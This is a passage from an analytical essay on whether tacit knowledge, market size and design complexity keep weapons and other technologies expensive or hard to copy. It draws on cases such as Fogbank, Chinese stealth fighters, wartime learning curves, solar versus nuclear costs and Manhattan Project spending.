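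Something similar may be happening with missiles and drones. American engineers copied Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone in 18 months, at $55,000 each. The Pentagon is also ordering thousands of new cruise missiles designed for cheap, fast production, although CSIS warns that their makers still need more factory capacity and reliable funding. An earlier Air Force project is a reason for caution. Its target was an uncrewed plane for $3 million, but eight years later the expected price of that plane's descendant was $25 million to $30 million.

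Expensive weapons can also spread. A country that wants 20 of the weapons in the first example needs about $11 billion, which many governments could raise over several years if they wanted the weapons badly enough. It may also be able to get weapons from another country instead of building them. The United States has given Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers and 10,000 Javelins, so Ukraine has them without paying to develop either missile or building a factory to make them.

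## The case that know-how limits spread more than price

A government that had a full set of drawings and the $11 billion needed for a run of 20 weapons could still fail to build one that works. People who study how weapons are made often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain.

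If weapons depend on skill of this kind, cheap parts and leaked blueprints help a newcomer less than one would expect. A country that stops making a weapon may also lose the skill to make it.

### What weapons designers know

The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). The two University of Edinburgh sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about how designers work, avoiding anything secret. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines*.

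By the late 1980s American designers had the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they told the two sociologists that the programs left out major pieces of physics. One said the programs explained at best 95% of what happens in an explosion, and sometimes only 50%. The designers thought a prediction was "pretty good" if the energy released in the test came within 25% of it.

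Designers relied on what they called judgement, built up over years of tests, to decide when to trust a program. A new designer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One man had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. The United States had about fifty good designers at the time by one estimate, and about seventy by another.

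The factories depended on judgement too. They often nicked or scratched components, and throwing away or fully testing every damaged one would have cost far too much. They sent reports to the laboratories, and designers at Livermore in California decided whether the damage mattered in 150 to 200 cases a month for each type of weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer from this that people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The physics would survive in textbooks. But if nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original invention. Ritchie (2023) takes up the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* and argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart the whole system of people and organisations behind the weapons.

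The two sociologists acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the designers were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much testing had taught them. American warheads were also small, light and close to the limits of what would work, so experience mattered more than it would for a crude bomb. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. This seriously limits the argument, because a new nuclear state's first bomb can be crude.

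Livermore itself had looked into part of this question in a secret project, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory asked three young physicists who didn't know how nuclear weapons worked to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper, so the project shows how far open knowledge goes in design and is much weaker evidence about making the parts.

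### Copying the bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a different design.

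These dates probably make skill look more important than it was, because both countries also had to build plants to make plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so after a ruinous war. Fuchs's information also helped, if Holloway is right that spying saved a year or two.

Livermore's early history is clearer evidence that know-how limits spread, because its designers had no trouble getting fissile material. According to the historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. However, the designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar materials and methods, so they might have done better by copying an existing design.

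Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because he thinks a state without it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will probably succeed.

Newcomers can also sometimes buy a machine that replaces skill. PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone who can operate it. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore hold a technology back for a few years and then largely disappear.

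### Fogbank

The United States itself had to relearn part of how to make nuclear weapons. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The work required a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the government had made in the 1980s.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what went wrong. The old plant had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot line. The weapons agency had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time.

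The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The problems with Fogbank cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. The agency's estimates for the whole W76 programme ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so these problems added only about 1% to 3% to its cost.

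Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The auditors blamed much of it on poor management, since the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. The agency had also stopped using the pilot line for a time because it moved the money to other programmes. The agency denied forgetting the recipe but admitted that the retirements had made the job harder, in a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

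The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a franker account in Los Alamos's own journal, which said that most of the original workers were no longer available and that staff had reconstructed the process from old records. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which discusses the same article, points to an impurity as the key. If that is right, the original workers may never have known why their process worked, so asking them might not have helped.

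Fogbank supports the claim that a country can lose a skill, but it is a limited test of whether people could uninvent the bomb. For less than two decades, the United States had been unable to make one material, and it still had its laboratories, some records and a pilot line. It resumed production within about eight years of deciding to restart.

Good records can also make a gap in production less damaging. Los Alamos is now making plutonium cores with the help of documents from Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says workers at Rocky Flats wrote down every process in detail.

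### Weapons laboratories without tests

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who went to Livermore in 1987 to study its scientists, found that tests had been a form of apprenticeship. Young designers learned from the tests, and their seniors judged them by the results. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005), his essay on three generations of weapons scientists, calls the withering of a field of knowledge "involution".

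The laboratories did find a substitute for test explosions. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, a later essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson describes how the government paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and other equipment to train a new generation. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion. Managers told him that the country still relies on its designers' judgement, and that the new equipment builds and tests that judgement as explosions once did.

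Gusterson is not fully convinced. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgement. The laser's former director had predicted that by late 2012 a fusion experiment would release more energy than the laser put in, but this first happened in December 2022.

A rich state can probably keep most of the skill alive without tests, but this costs billions of dollars a year, and the state cannot fully check the result. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer who supported a test ban, wanted factories to keep making identical copies of tested designs, which would be simpler and need less new judgement. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed doubted that a copy is ever quite identical, because suppliers close, materials change and different people do the work.

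### Battleships and stealth fighters

Nuclear weapons are unusually secret, and very few people design them, but the brothers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, make a similar argument about advanced weapons in general. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they think copying has become harder over the past 150 years. They reject the common belief that a rising power can catch up cheaply by copying the leader, and they disagree with the many scholars who think global trade, dual-use parts and computer hacking have made copying easier still.

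Their explanation is growing design complexity, meaning the number of parts and how far a change in one forces changes in others. When American engineers added radar-absorbing material to the U-2 spy plane, it spoiled the plane's aerodynamics, and they lost an aircraft and its pilot in the first test. A couple of badly tightened fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

Drawings do not pass on all the experience needed to avoid such mistakes. As weapons became more complex, their makers changed how they developed and produced them, and came to need much deeper know-how than a shipyard did in 1900. A country that steals the plans still has to build up that know-how and the supporting industry, so the theft saves much less time and money than it once would have.

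The Gillis test this with two cases. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed almost entirely with big guns, which made older battleships obsolete. Germany had its first battleship of the new type in service by 1909, although the ship still used an older kind of steam engine.

China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, a series in which the brothers answer a critic, lists some of that help. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineers published technical details from the 1980s. After Serbia shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in the 1990s, Russia and China examined the wreck. In the 2000s China began a huge campaign of industrial and cyber espionage.

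Yet the Gillis judged that by 2019, 14 years after the American F-22 fighter entered service, no other country had its equal. They thought China's J-20 stealth fighter had weak engines and troublesome flight-control software. The J-15, a Chinese naval fighter, was so underpowered that it had to take off from its carrier with half its fuel or half its missiles. They concluded China would not easily match American weapons any time soon.

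One weakness of the comparison is that the two copiers started from different positions. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, with large shipyards and steelworks. China was much further behind the United States when it began work on stealth fighters in the 1990s. That gap, rather than complexity, may explain some of the difference in speed.

### The criticism and the replies

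Robert Farley, a political scientist who largely agrees with the Gillis, objects to their choice of *Dreadnought*. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he calls it an "architectural" innovation that mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided munitions are a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more fully than stealth.

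In their first reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis point out that several of *Dreadnought*'s components were also new. Steam turbines, for example, had reached warships only in the late 1890s. The F-22, by contrast, improved on earlier stealth aircraft, engines and sensors, so by Farley's definition it might count as architectural too. The Gillis also say their theory compares the most advanced weapons of different periods and is not meant to explain why some weapons of one period are easier to copy than others.

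That defence is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting proliferation. A state can often do a lot of damage with one of the easier weapons of its time, and Farley's example suggests that a good copier can master those.

Farley also noted that China was ahead of everyone except the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered that second place may be worth little when stealth aircraft must evade radars that keep improving. This is true of a war against the United States, but a fighter that American radar can find may still be able to defeat a smaller neighbour's air force. The debate continued in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in *International Security*, the same journal as the original article.

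China has since partly caught up. New J-20s use Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. China had built more than 200 J-20s by the end of 2025, while the United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011 after building fewer than 200. China has a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and in December 2024 two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities. A carrier that entered service in November 2025 launches aircraft by catapult, which removes much of the J-15's problem with take-off weight.

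Nobody outside the two governments can say how visible the J-20 is to radar or how long its engines last, so it may still be worse than the F-22. The Gillis were right that copying took a long time even with stolen designs. Their forecast that China would not catch up "any time soon" looks weaker, because China has kept building fighters and has presumably gained the experience it lacked. If skill comes from practice, a determined imitator with a large budget should eventually acquire it.

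### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars who answered the Gillis, had already proposed what he calls adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Cost matters less when civilian firms already make the underlying technology. Reorganising is hardest for old organisations that define their job narrowly and rarely experiment.

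Aircraft carriers have spread slowly because they require both money and know-how. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but only a handful of navies can launch jets from ships today. The ship, its aircraft and its escorts cost billions of dollars, and a navy also has to train pilots and deck crews and learn to fight in a new way. China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and did not commission it until 2012.

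Suicide bombing spread much faster. Its modern use began in Lebanon in the early 1980s, and by the mid-1990s groups in Sri Lanka, the Palestinian territories and elsewhere had adopted it. It costs very little, so money cannot explain who adopted it. Horowitz found that young groups adopted it more readily than old ones with settled methods. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain could have afforded it, but neither made it part of its campaign. Their political aims and need for public support may explain this as well as their age does.

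### A rich buyer can still fail

The know-how argument partly overlaps with the small-markets argument, because workers keep their skill by making things, and they can keep making things only if customers keep ordering. Benkard estimated that an aircraft maker lost 4% of its experience each month. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after ten idle years. Nobody knows whether Fogbank workers forgot that quickly, but almost all of them had left, so the agency could not rely on experienced managers as the airliner makers did after their strikes.

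The two arguments differ about a buyer with plenty of money. If small markets are the only obstacle, a government willing to pay a very high price can get the weapon, but if skill is also missing, it may pay and get nothing. Dennis gives the example of Libya. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have run one. The country had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could use.

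Money also does little to shorten the ten years it takes to train a designer, though a laboratory or government can sometimes hire one who is already trained. In the 1930s only people who had built a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could reliably build another, so a laboratory in Washington brought in a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it. Iran appears to have done something similar with a former Soviet weapons scientist. The United States had set up several programmes to stop such people from selling their skills, but they seem not to have stopped this one.

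## Does demand bring costs down, and for which products?

A government could try to make an expensive technology cheap by ordering far more of it and relying on Wright's law to lower the cost. This works only if making more units causes the cost to fall. But people also buy more of something once it has become cheap, so cost can fall as total output rises even if the makers learn nothing from production.

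William Nordhaus, the economist who worked out the price of light, showed how badly this can mislead. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model, in which an analyst who simply compares cost with total output will measure a learning exponent of:

(a + b × d) / (d + a × e)

Here b is the true exponent in Wright's law, a is the yearly fall in cost that would happen regardless of output, d is the yearly growth in demand at a constant price, and e is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose b is zero, meaning that production experience does not lower costs. If a and d are both 5% and e is 1, the analyst will measure an exponent of 0.5, which implies a learning rate of 29% even though the true rate is zero.

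Analysts can try to correct for this by adding a time trend, which captures cost changes that would have happened anyway. But the total output of most products grows by a steady percentage each year, so analysts can rarely distinguish the effect of output from the effect of time. To separate them, researchers need products whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price.

### Weapons production in the Second World War

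American weapons production in the Second World War comes close to this. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and what the armed forces ordered depended largely on events on the battlefield. In 1940 officials used twelve criteria to place contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had dropped price and used only three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Price may still have affected the choice between two similar aircraft, but it can't explain the build-up as a whole.

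Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September and had cut back sharply by the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after the cutback, roughly in line with the total number built. If it had depended on how fast Ford was making the cars, it should have gone up again when production slowed.

Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles. The second gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third covers contract prices for branches of the War Department.

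The researchers then estimated how much costs fell as total output grew, and how much they fell each month regardless of output. American factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and built about 300,000 during it. To account for what firms had already learned, the researchers treated each model as if its makers had started with experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. The table converts their main results into percentages.

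| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of total output | Fall per month from the time trend | Time trend's share of the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. The labour figures come mostly from aircraft plants, where costs fell unusually fast, so the unit costs and contract prices are probably a better guide to weapons in general, though their results are less certain. When the researchers gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to rule one out.

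"Experience" in these results includes anything else that grew with total output, such as research or new machinery. The economist Peter Thompson had already found that better equipment accounted for most of the productivity gains in building Liberty ships, the wartime cargo ships that economists had long used as an example of learning. Whether the gains come from practice or equipment makes little difference to a firm with few orders, since it gets less practice and has less reason to buy the equipment.

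Officials also tended to give orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, so some plants may have received large orders because they were already improving. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in the usual estimates of learning. To avoid this problem, he measured demand on each aircraft plant by the output of all other plants making the same broad type, such as bombers, because that depended on military strategy. A 1% rise in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1%.

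The gain was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already working close to full capacity. These plants were more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, and passed more work to subcontractors. A factory with idle machines can meet a new order without changing its methods, so a modest increase in orders may do little to lower costs at a missile plant running well below capacity.

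### What a product with few buyers loses

If about half of the usual fall in cost comes from experience, the cost of a product with few buyers should still fall about half as fast as usual. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year in a fast-growing market, after 20 years it is 12% of what it was at the start. Without the half that comes from experience, the cost would fall by about 5% a year and end at 35%. The product would then cost almost three times as much as it would have with a large market, but still far less than it did at the start.

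This supports the view that everything useful becomes cheap in time. Under Wright's law, the earlier product with sales of 100 a year would take a century to fall another 20% in cost, but with a time trend of 5% a year it would take a little over four years. However, the wartime trend lasted only a few years, in an economy straining to produce more of everything, so we can't assume that the cost of a weapon bought in small numbers in peacetime would keep falling this way for decades. The wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, which is rarely true of weapons factories today.

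Lafond and colleagues found that the number made per month had almost no effect on cost once they had allowed for total output and time. Defence cost analysts disagree about whether the rate of production matters. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) describe a separate saving from faster production, which spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units and earns discounts on parts. Johnstone (2017) notes that this seems like common sense, but not everyone in the field accepts it.

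The two views may describe different conditions. Wartime plants were so busy that they had little idle capacity to pay for, while a peacetime factory may have a lot. Even in peacetime, according to GAO's *Aircraft Unit Costs*, cutting yearly orders would raise unit costs less for some established aircraft, including the F-15 and F-16 fighters, than for others. Contractors who know about a cut in advance can also avoid much of the increase by reducing their overheads.

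### Why learning rates differ

The effect of experience on costs varied widely between wartime products, and it varies even more between transistors and wind turbines. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) offer an explanation based on how a product's parts depend on one another.

Their model treats a technology as a set of parts, or steps in a process, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a part at random and redesigns it, which changes the cost of that part and of every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the new design if their combined cost falls, and otherwise keeps the old one.

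Suppose every part of a product costs 10 cents, and after a redesign each part it affects is equally likely to cost anything from zero to $1. A redesign that affects only one part has a 10% chance of making it cheaper. If the redesign affects two parts, the chance that their combined cost falls is only 2%. With three parts, the chance is less than half of 1%.

Improvements become rarer as the parts get cheaper, and they become rarer much faster when the parts are linked. After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to:

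(number of attempts)^(-1/(γ × d*))

In the simplest case, a change to any part affects the same number of parts, and the design complexity, d*, is that number. The other constant, γ, measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and it equals 1 in the example above. If attempts at improvement rise in proportion to total output, the relationship is Wright's law with b equal to 1/(γ × d*). The table shows the results when γ is 1.

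| Parts affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts needed to cut cost by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 7% | 10 billion times |

Links between a product's parts slow its improvement. The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, although a product with more parts takes longer to start improving quickly.

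In real products, some parts have more links than others. A part can become cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, and its progress depends on whichever of these redesigns affects the fewest parts. The part for which this minimum is highest sets d* for the whole product. In one simulation of a seven-part design, one part could improve only through redesigns that affected at least four parts, while every other part could improve through a redesign that affected two or fewer. That one part came to make up most of the cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

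This fits the earlier point that cheap computers and metal do little to lower the cost of a product when most of that cost comes from one specialised component. One possible remedy is to simplify existing technologies. Frenken, a researcher who commented on the work for MIT News, thought that firms and governments should spend research money on this as well as on inventing new technologies.

The model leaves out a lot. For example, engineers choose which parts to redesign, and they sometimes remove the links between parts. The constant γ is hard to measure separately, so almost any learning rate could fit some combination of γ and d*. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by mapping the links in many different products and checking whether costs fell more slowly for the more interconnected designs. Until someone does this on a large scale, the model is a plausible account of why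 complexity slows learning, and the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

### Complexity and customisation

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) argue that learning can also be slow because makers have to adapt some products to each place or customer. They reviewed published learning rates for 12 low-carbon technologies and arranged the technologies on a grid. One axis shows design complexity, from simple through "design-intensive" to complex. The other shows customisation, from standardised through "mass-customised", where makers adapt a common platform, to fully customised.

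In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt explained complexity to Roberts by comparing a phone with a wind turbine. A phone has many components, but a bigger battery of the same voltage will still work in it. Longer blades on a wind turbine put more strain on the rest of the machine, which may then fall apart.

The nine squares of the grid make up three types.

| Type | Squares on the grid | Examples | Learning |
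|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar panels, LED lights | Fast, about 20% to 25% per doubling for solar |
| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customised or both | Wind turbines, electric cars | Slower |
| 3 | Complex, fully customised or both | Nuclear power stations, biomass plants, refitting old buildings | Little, and sometimes costs rise |

Engineers cannot easily simulate a complex product or test it in a laboratory, so they have to learn from full-scale examples, as IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains. With a customised product, much of what they learn in one place does not apply in the next. The design of a biomass power station, for instance, depends on what it burns.

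A product's position on the grid can change. Early wind turbines varied a lot from place to place, but manufacturers later developed standard platforms and changed only details such as the blade coating. Malhotra warns against forcing standardisation too early, because it can lock in a poor design.

Schmidt later added that simplicity alone is not enough. A stone axe is simple, but making one takes about five steps, so there is little to improve. A solar panel is also simple, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and most of the savings came from improving those steps. For example, manufacturers learned to slice silicon much thinner and waste less of it. In work that was still unpublished when he spoke, he and Malhotra were finding that high learning rates seem to need some complexity in manufacturing. Chips fit this pattern too, since making a modern one takes hundreds of steps. Their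 finding goes beyond McNerney's model, in which extra steps don't affect the long-run learning rate.

The grid is a rough guide, because Malhotra and Schmidt drew it up for technologies whose learning rates were already known, and placing a product on it takes judgement. It is most useful for ruling out bad comparisons. Schmidt complains that many forecasts for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, use the learning rate of solar panels. He thinks the grid can be used to distinguish a rate of 10% or 12% from one of 20% or 25%, but not 12% from 15%.

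### Solar panels and nuclear power stations

Kleidon and Lesch (2024), in *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?*, compare solar and nuclear power as opposite extremes. A kilowatt of solar panels cost about $10,000 in the early 1990s and about $250 in 2022. French nuclear power stations cost about 5,000 francs per kilowatt when the country began its main building programme and, after adjusting for inflation, almost twice as much by the 1990s.

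Later European reactors went much further over budget. Flamanville 3, a 1,600-megawatt reactor in Normandy, was supposed to cost €3.3 billion, or about €2,100 per kilowatt. By 2024 the estimate was €23 billion, or about €14,400 per kilowatt, and the reactor was eleven years late. Hinkley Point C in England, which has twice the capacity, was expected to cost about €31 billion, double the 2008 estimate.

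These figures exaggerate the gap between the two technologies. The solar price covers only the panels, not the land, wiring or installation, and a reactor produces several times as much electricity per kilowatt of capacity because it also runs at night. Still, the price of solar panels fell by more than 97% while the cost of reactors rose.

Part of the reason is that far more solar panels than reactors have been built. In Kleidon and Lesch's figures, the world had 1,055 gigawatts of solar power and 374 gigawatts of nuclear power. At 400 watts a panel, the solar capacity is about 2.6 billion panels, or 31 doublings from the first one. The nuclear capacity is only about 400 reactors, or fewer than nine doublings. Even so, with a learning rate of 20%, the 400th reactor would have cost about 85% less than the first.

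A small market therefore cannot be the whole explanation. France built dozens of reactors for one national buyer over about twenty years, and costs still rose despite this unusually steady demand. Complexity is a likely cause, along with changes in design and safety rules from one reactor to the next.

Sources disagree about how bad nuclear power's cost record is. Malhotra told Roberts that centralised national programmes in France and South Korea reduced costs somewhat, which seems to contradict Kleidon and Lesch on France. French costs may have fallen within a series of similar reactors and risen when the country moved to a new design. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply, even though costs have risen worldwide.

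Lessons from building reactors in South Korea are hard to apply elsewhere because each country has its own safety rules and process for approving designs. A builder may have only a handful of earlier projects to learn from, even though hundreds of reactors exist worldwide. Solar panels avoid this problem because they are much the same everywhere.

Installing a solar panel is more like building a reactor, because it depends on local workers, permits and competition. Rooftop systems still cost much more to install in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Atouife and Jenkins warn that trade barriers could also limit how much makers of factory-made goods in different countries learn from each other. Their example is the electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Chinese electrolysers of one common type are already much cheaper than Western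 ones. If engineers, equipment and investment can't cross the border, Western makers may not benefit from what Chinese makers learn, and may lose even more orders to the cheaper machines.

Cheap solar power can also make nuclear power more expensive by taking some of its market. The nuclear technology doesn't change, but its high fixed costs are spread over less electricity. Kleidon and Lesch put the fixed costs of a nuclear power station at €420 per kilowatt a year, plus €13 for each megawatt-hour it produces. If the station runs all year, a megawatt-hour costs about €61. If solar and wind power reduce its running time to 35% of the year, the cost rises to about €150. For a gas power station, which is cheap to build, the same change raises the cost from about €32 to €45. Both writers oppose a return to nuclear power in Germany, and a country with less sun and wind might run its reactors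 for more of the year.

### Why military aircraft cost more each time

Like reactors, fighter aircraft are complex and few in number, and governments buy them. Norman Augustine found that their price rises tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year. Orders have shrunk. According to CSIS, the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in the 2025 financial year, 72% fewer than it bought in 1985.

Smaller orders could account for only a small part of such a rise. If a production run shrinks by 72% and the learning rate is 20%, the last aircraft costs about 50% more to build. At Augustine's rate, the price rises by that much in three and a half years. Each aircraft's share of the development cost also becomes 3.6 times as large, but this does not affect the F-35's $140 million price, which excludes research and development.

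*The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production*, a Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the cost of American fighters grew by about 7% a year from one generation to the next, doubling every decade, even after adjusting for inflation and smaller quantities. The cost of fighters made by other NATO countries followed almost the same trend, as did the cost of Soviet fighters, as far as it could be estimated.

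The RAND study of 2008 reached a similar view, though press accounts such as Erwin's *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) make it sound more definite than RAND's own summary does. Erwin reported that RAND blamed buyers mainly for choosing quality over quantity, but RAND's summary does not rank the causes. Besides the buyers' demands, it lists rules that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. RAND also advised the Pentagon to keep its orders steady and encourage foreign competition, so it evidently thought the way the government buys aircraft affects their cost.

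Materials and equipment also rose from 45% of the cost of an aircraft in 1970 to 62% by the time of the study, partly because manufacturers were buying in more of the work. Titanium and other special metals had also become more expensive, and a company that makes a few dozen aircraft a year has little influence over the world price of titanium.

Price and order size affect each other, as they do for solar panels, but here the effect is to push prices up. A higher price means the Air Force can afford fewer aircraft, and a smaller order raises the price of each one. CSIS gives high cost as the reason the Air Force now buys so few. Small orders are therefore partly a result of high prices, so simply ordering more would not remove the original cause.

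During the Second World War, as today, the government was the main buyer of complicated aircraft. Ilzetzki notes that most contracts repaid the maker's costs and added a fixed fee, an arrangement that critics blame for high prices today. Costs still fell as the armed forces placed enormous orders and agreed to buy standard models, which separate centres then modified for particular uses. Boeing largely froze the design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 and went on to make thousands more. Today's buyers order far fewer aircraft and ask for more from each new generation.

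### What the Falcon 9 shows about purchasing

The government may still pay much more than it needs to for a given design. The best evidence is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, on which SpaceX spent about a tenth of the NASA cost model's estimate for a normal government programme. The comparison is for the same rocket and the same market, so the number of buyers cannot explain the gap.

The effect is very large when few rockets are built. A $4 billion development bill spread over 20 rockets adds about $200 million to the cost of each, while a $400 million bill adds $20 million. The government's version would have to sell 200 rockets to bring its development cost down to $20 million per rocket. A change in purchasing methods can therefore reduce the development cost per rocket as much as a tenfold increase in demand.

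In NASA's model, switching to commercial management cut the cost by a factor of 2.3. SpaceX spent less than a quarter of that lower figure. Its engineers, its design and its willingness to accept failures may all have contributed, so the whole saving cannot be attributed to the form of the contract. SpaceX also succeeded where other private rocket companies failed, and the comparison leaves out the money they lost. The figures cover only development, not the cost of building each rocket.

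CSIS blames the high cost of government aircraft partly on mergers between contractors, contracts that repay their costs, and the way the Pentagon sets its requirements. It also mentions pressure to spread work around the country to win votes in Congress. These factors plausibly explain why an American aircraft costs more than it needs to, but they explain the long rise in fighter prices less convincingly, because Soviet fighters seem to have followed much the same trend under a very different system.

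Purchasing methods and market size are also connected. SpaceX could hope to sell launches to satellite companies as well as NASA, so it had a reason to keep costs low and risk its own money. A firm whose only possible customer is one government has much less reason to do either, unless the government promises to buy from whoever does the job most cheaply. No company can develop nuclear weapons on its own initiative and offer them to several buyers, so nobody knows how much a SpaceX-style programme would reduce their cost.

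## Did nuclear weapons become cheaper to make?

A small plant to enrich uranium seems to cost far less now than it would have in 1945, but other parts of a nuclear arsenal have not had a similar fall in cost. Most of the money for the first bombs went on fissile material, and one kind, enriched uranium, also fuels civil power stations. It therefore has more buyers than nuclear weapons themselves, which are the standard example of a technology that stayed expensive because few buy it.

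### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The United States had spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), converts this to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars and breaks it down by site.

| Site or purpose | Cost in 2012 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25 enrichment plant | $8.2 billion | 27% |
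| Oak Ridge: Y-12 enrichment plant | $7.6 billion | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: everything else | $3.2 billion | 11% |
| Hanford plutonium works | $6.2 billion | 21% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | $1.6 billion | 5% |
| Los Alamos design laboratory | $1.2 billion | 4% |
| Other research and development | $1.1 billion | 4% |
| Government overhead | $0.6 billion | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $0.4 billion | 1% |

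Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. These two sites accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, accounted for 4%. Wellerstein thinks people remember the bomb as a feat of physics partly because the physics was the easiest part to declassify and the government kept quiet about the factories.

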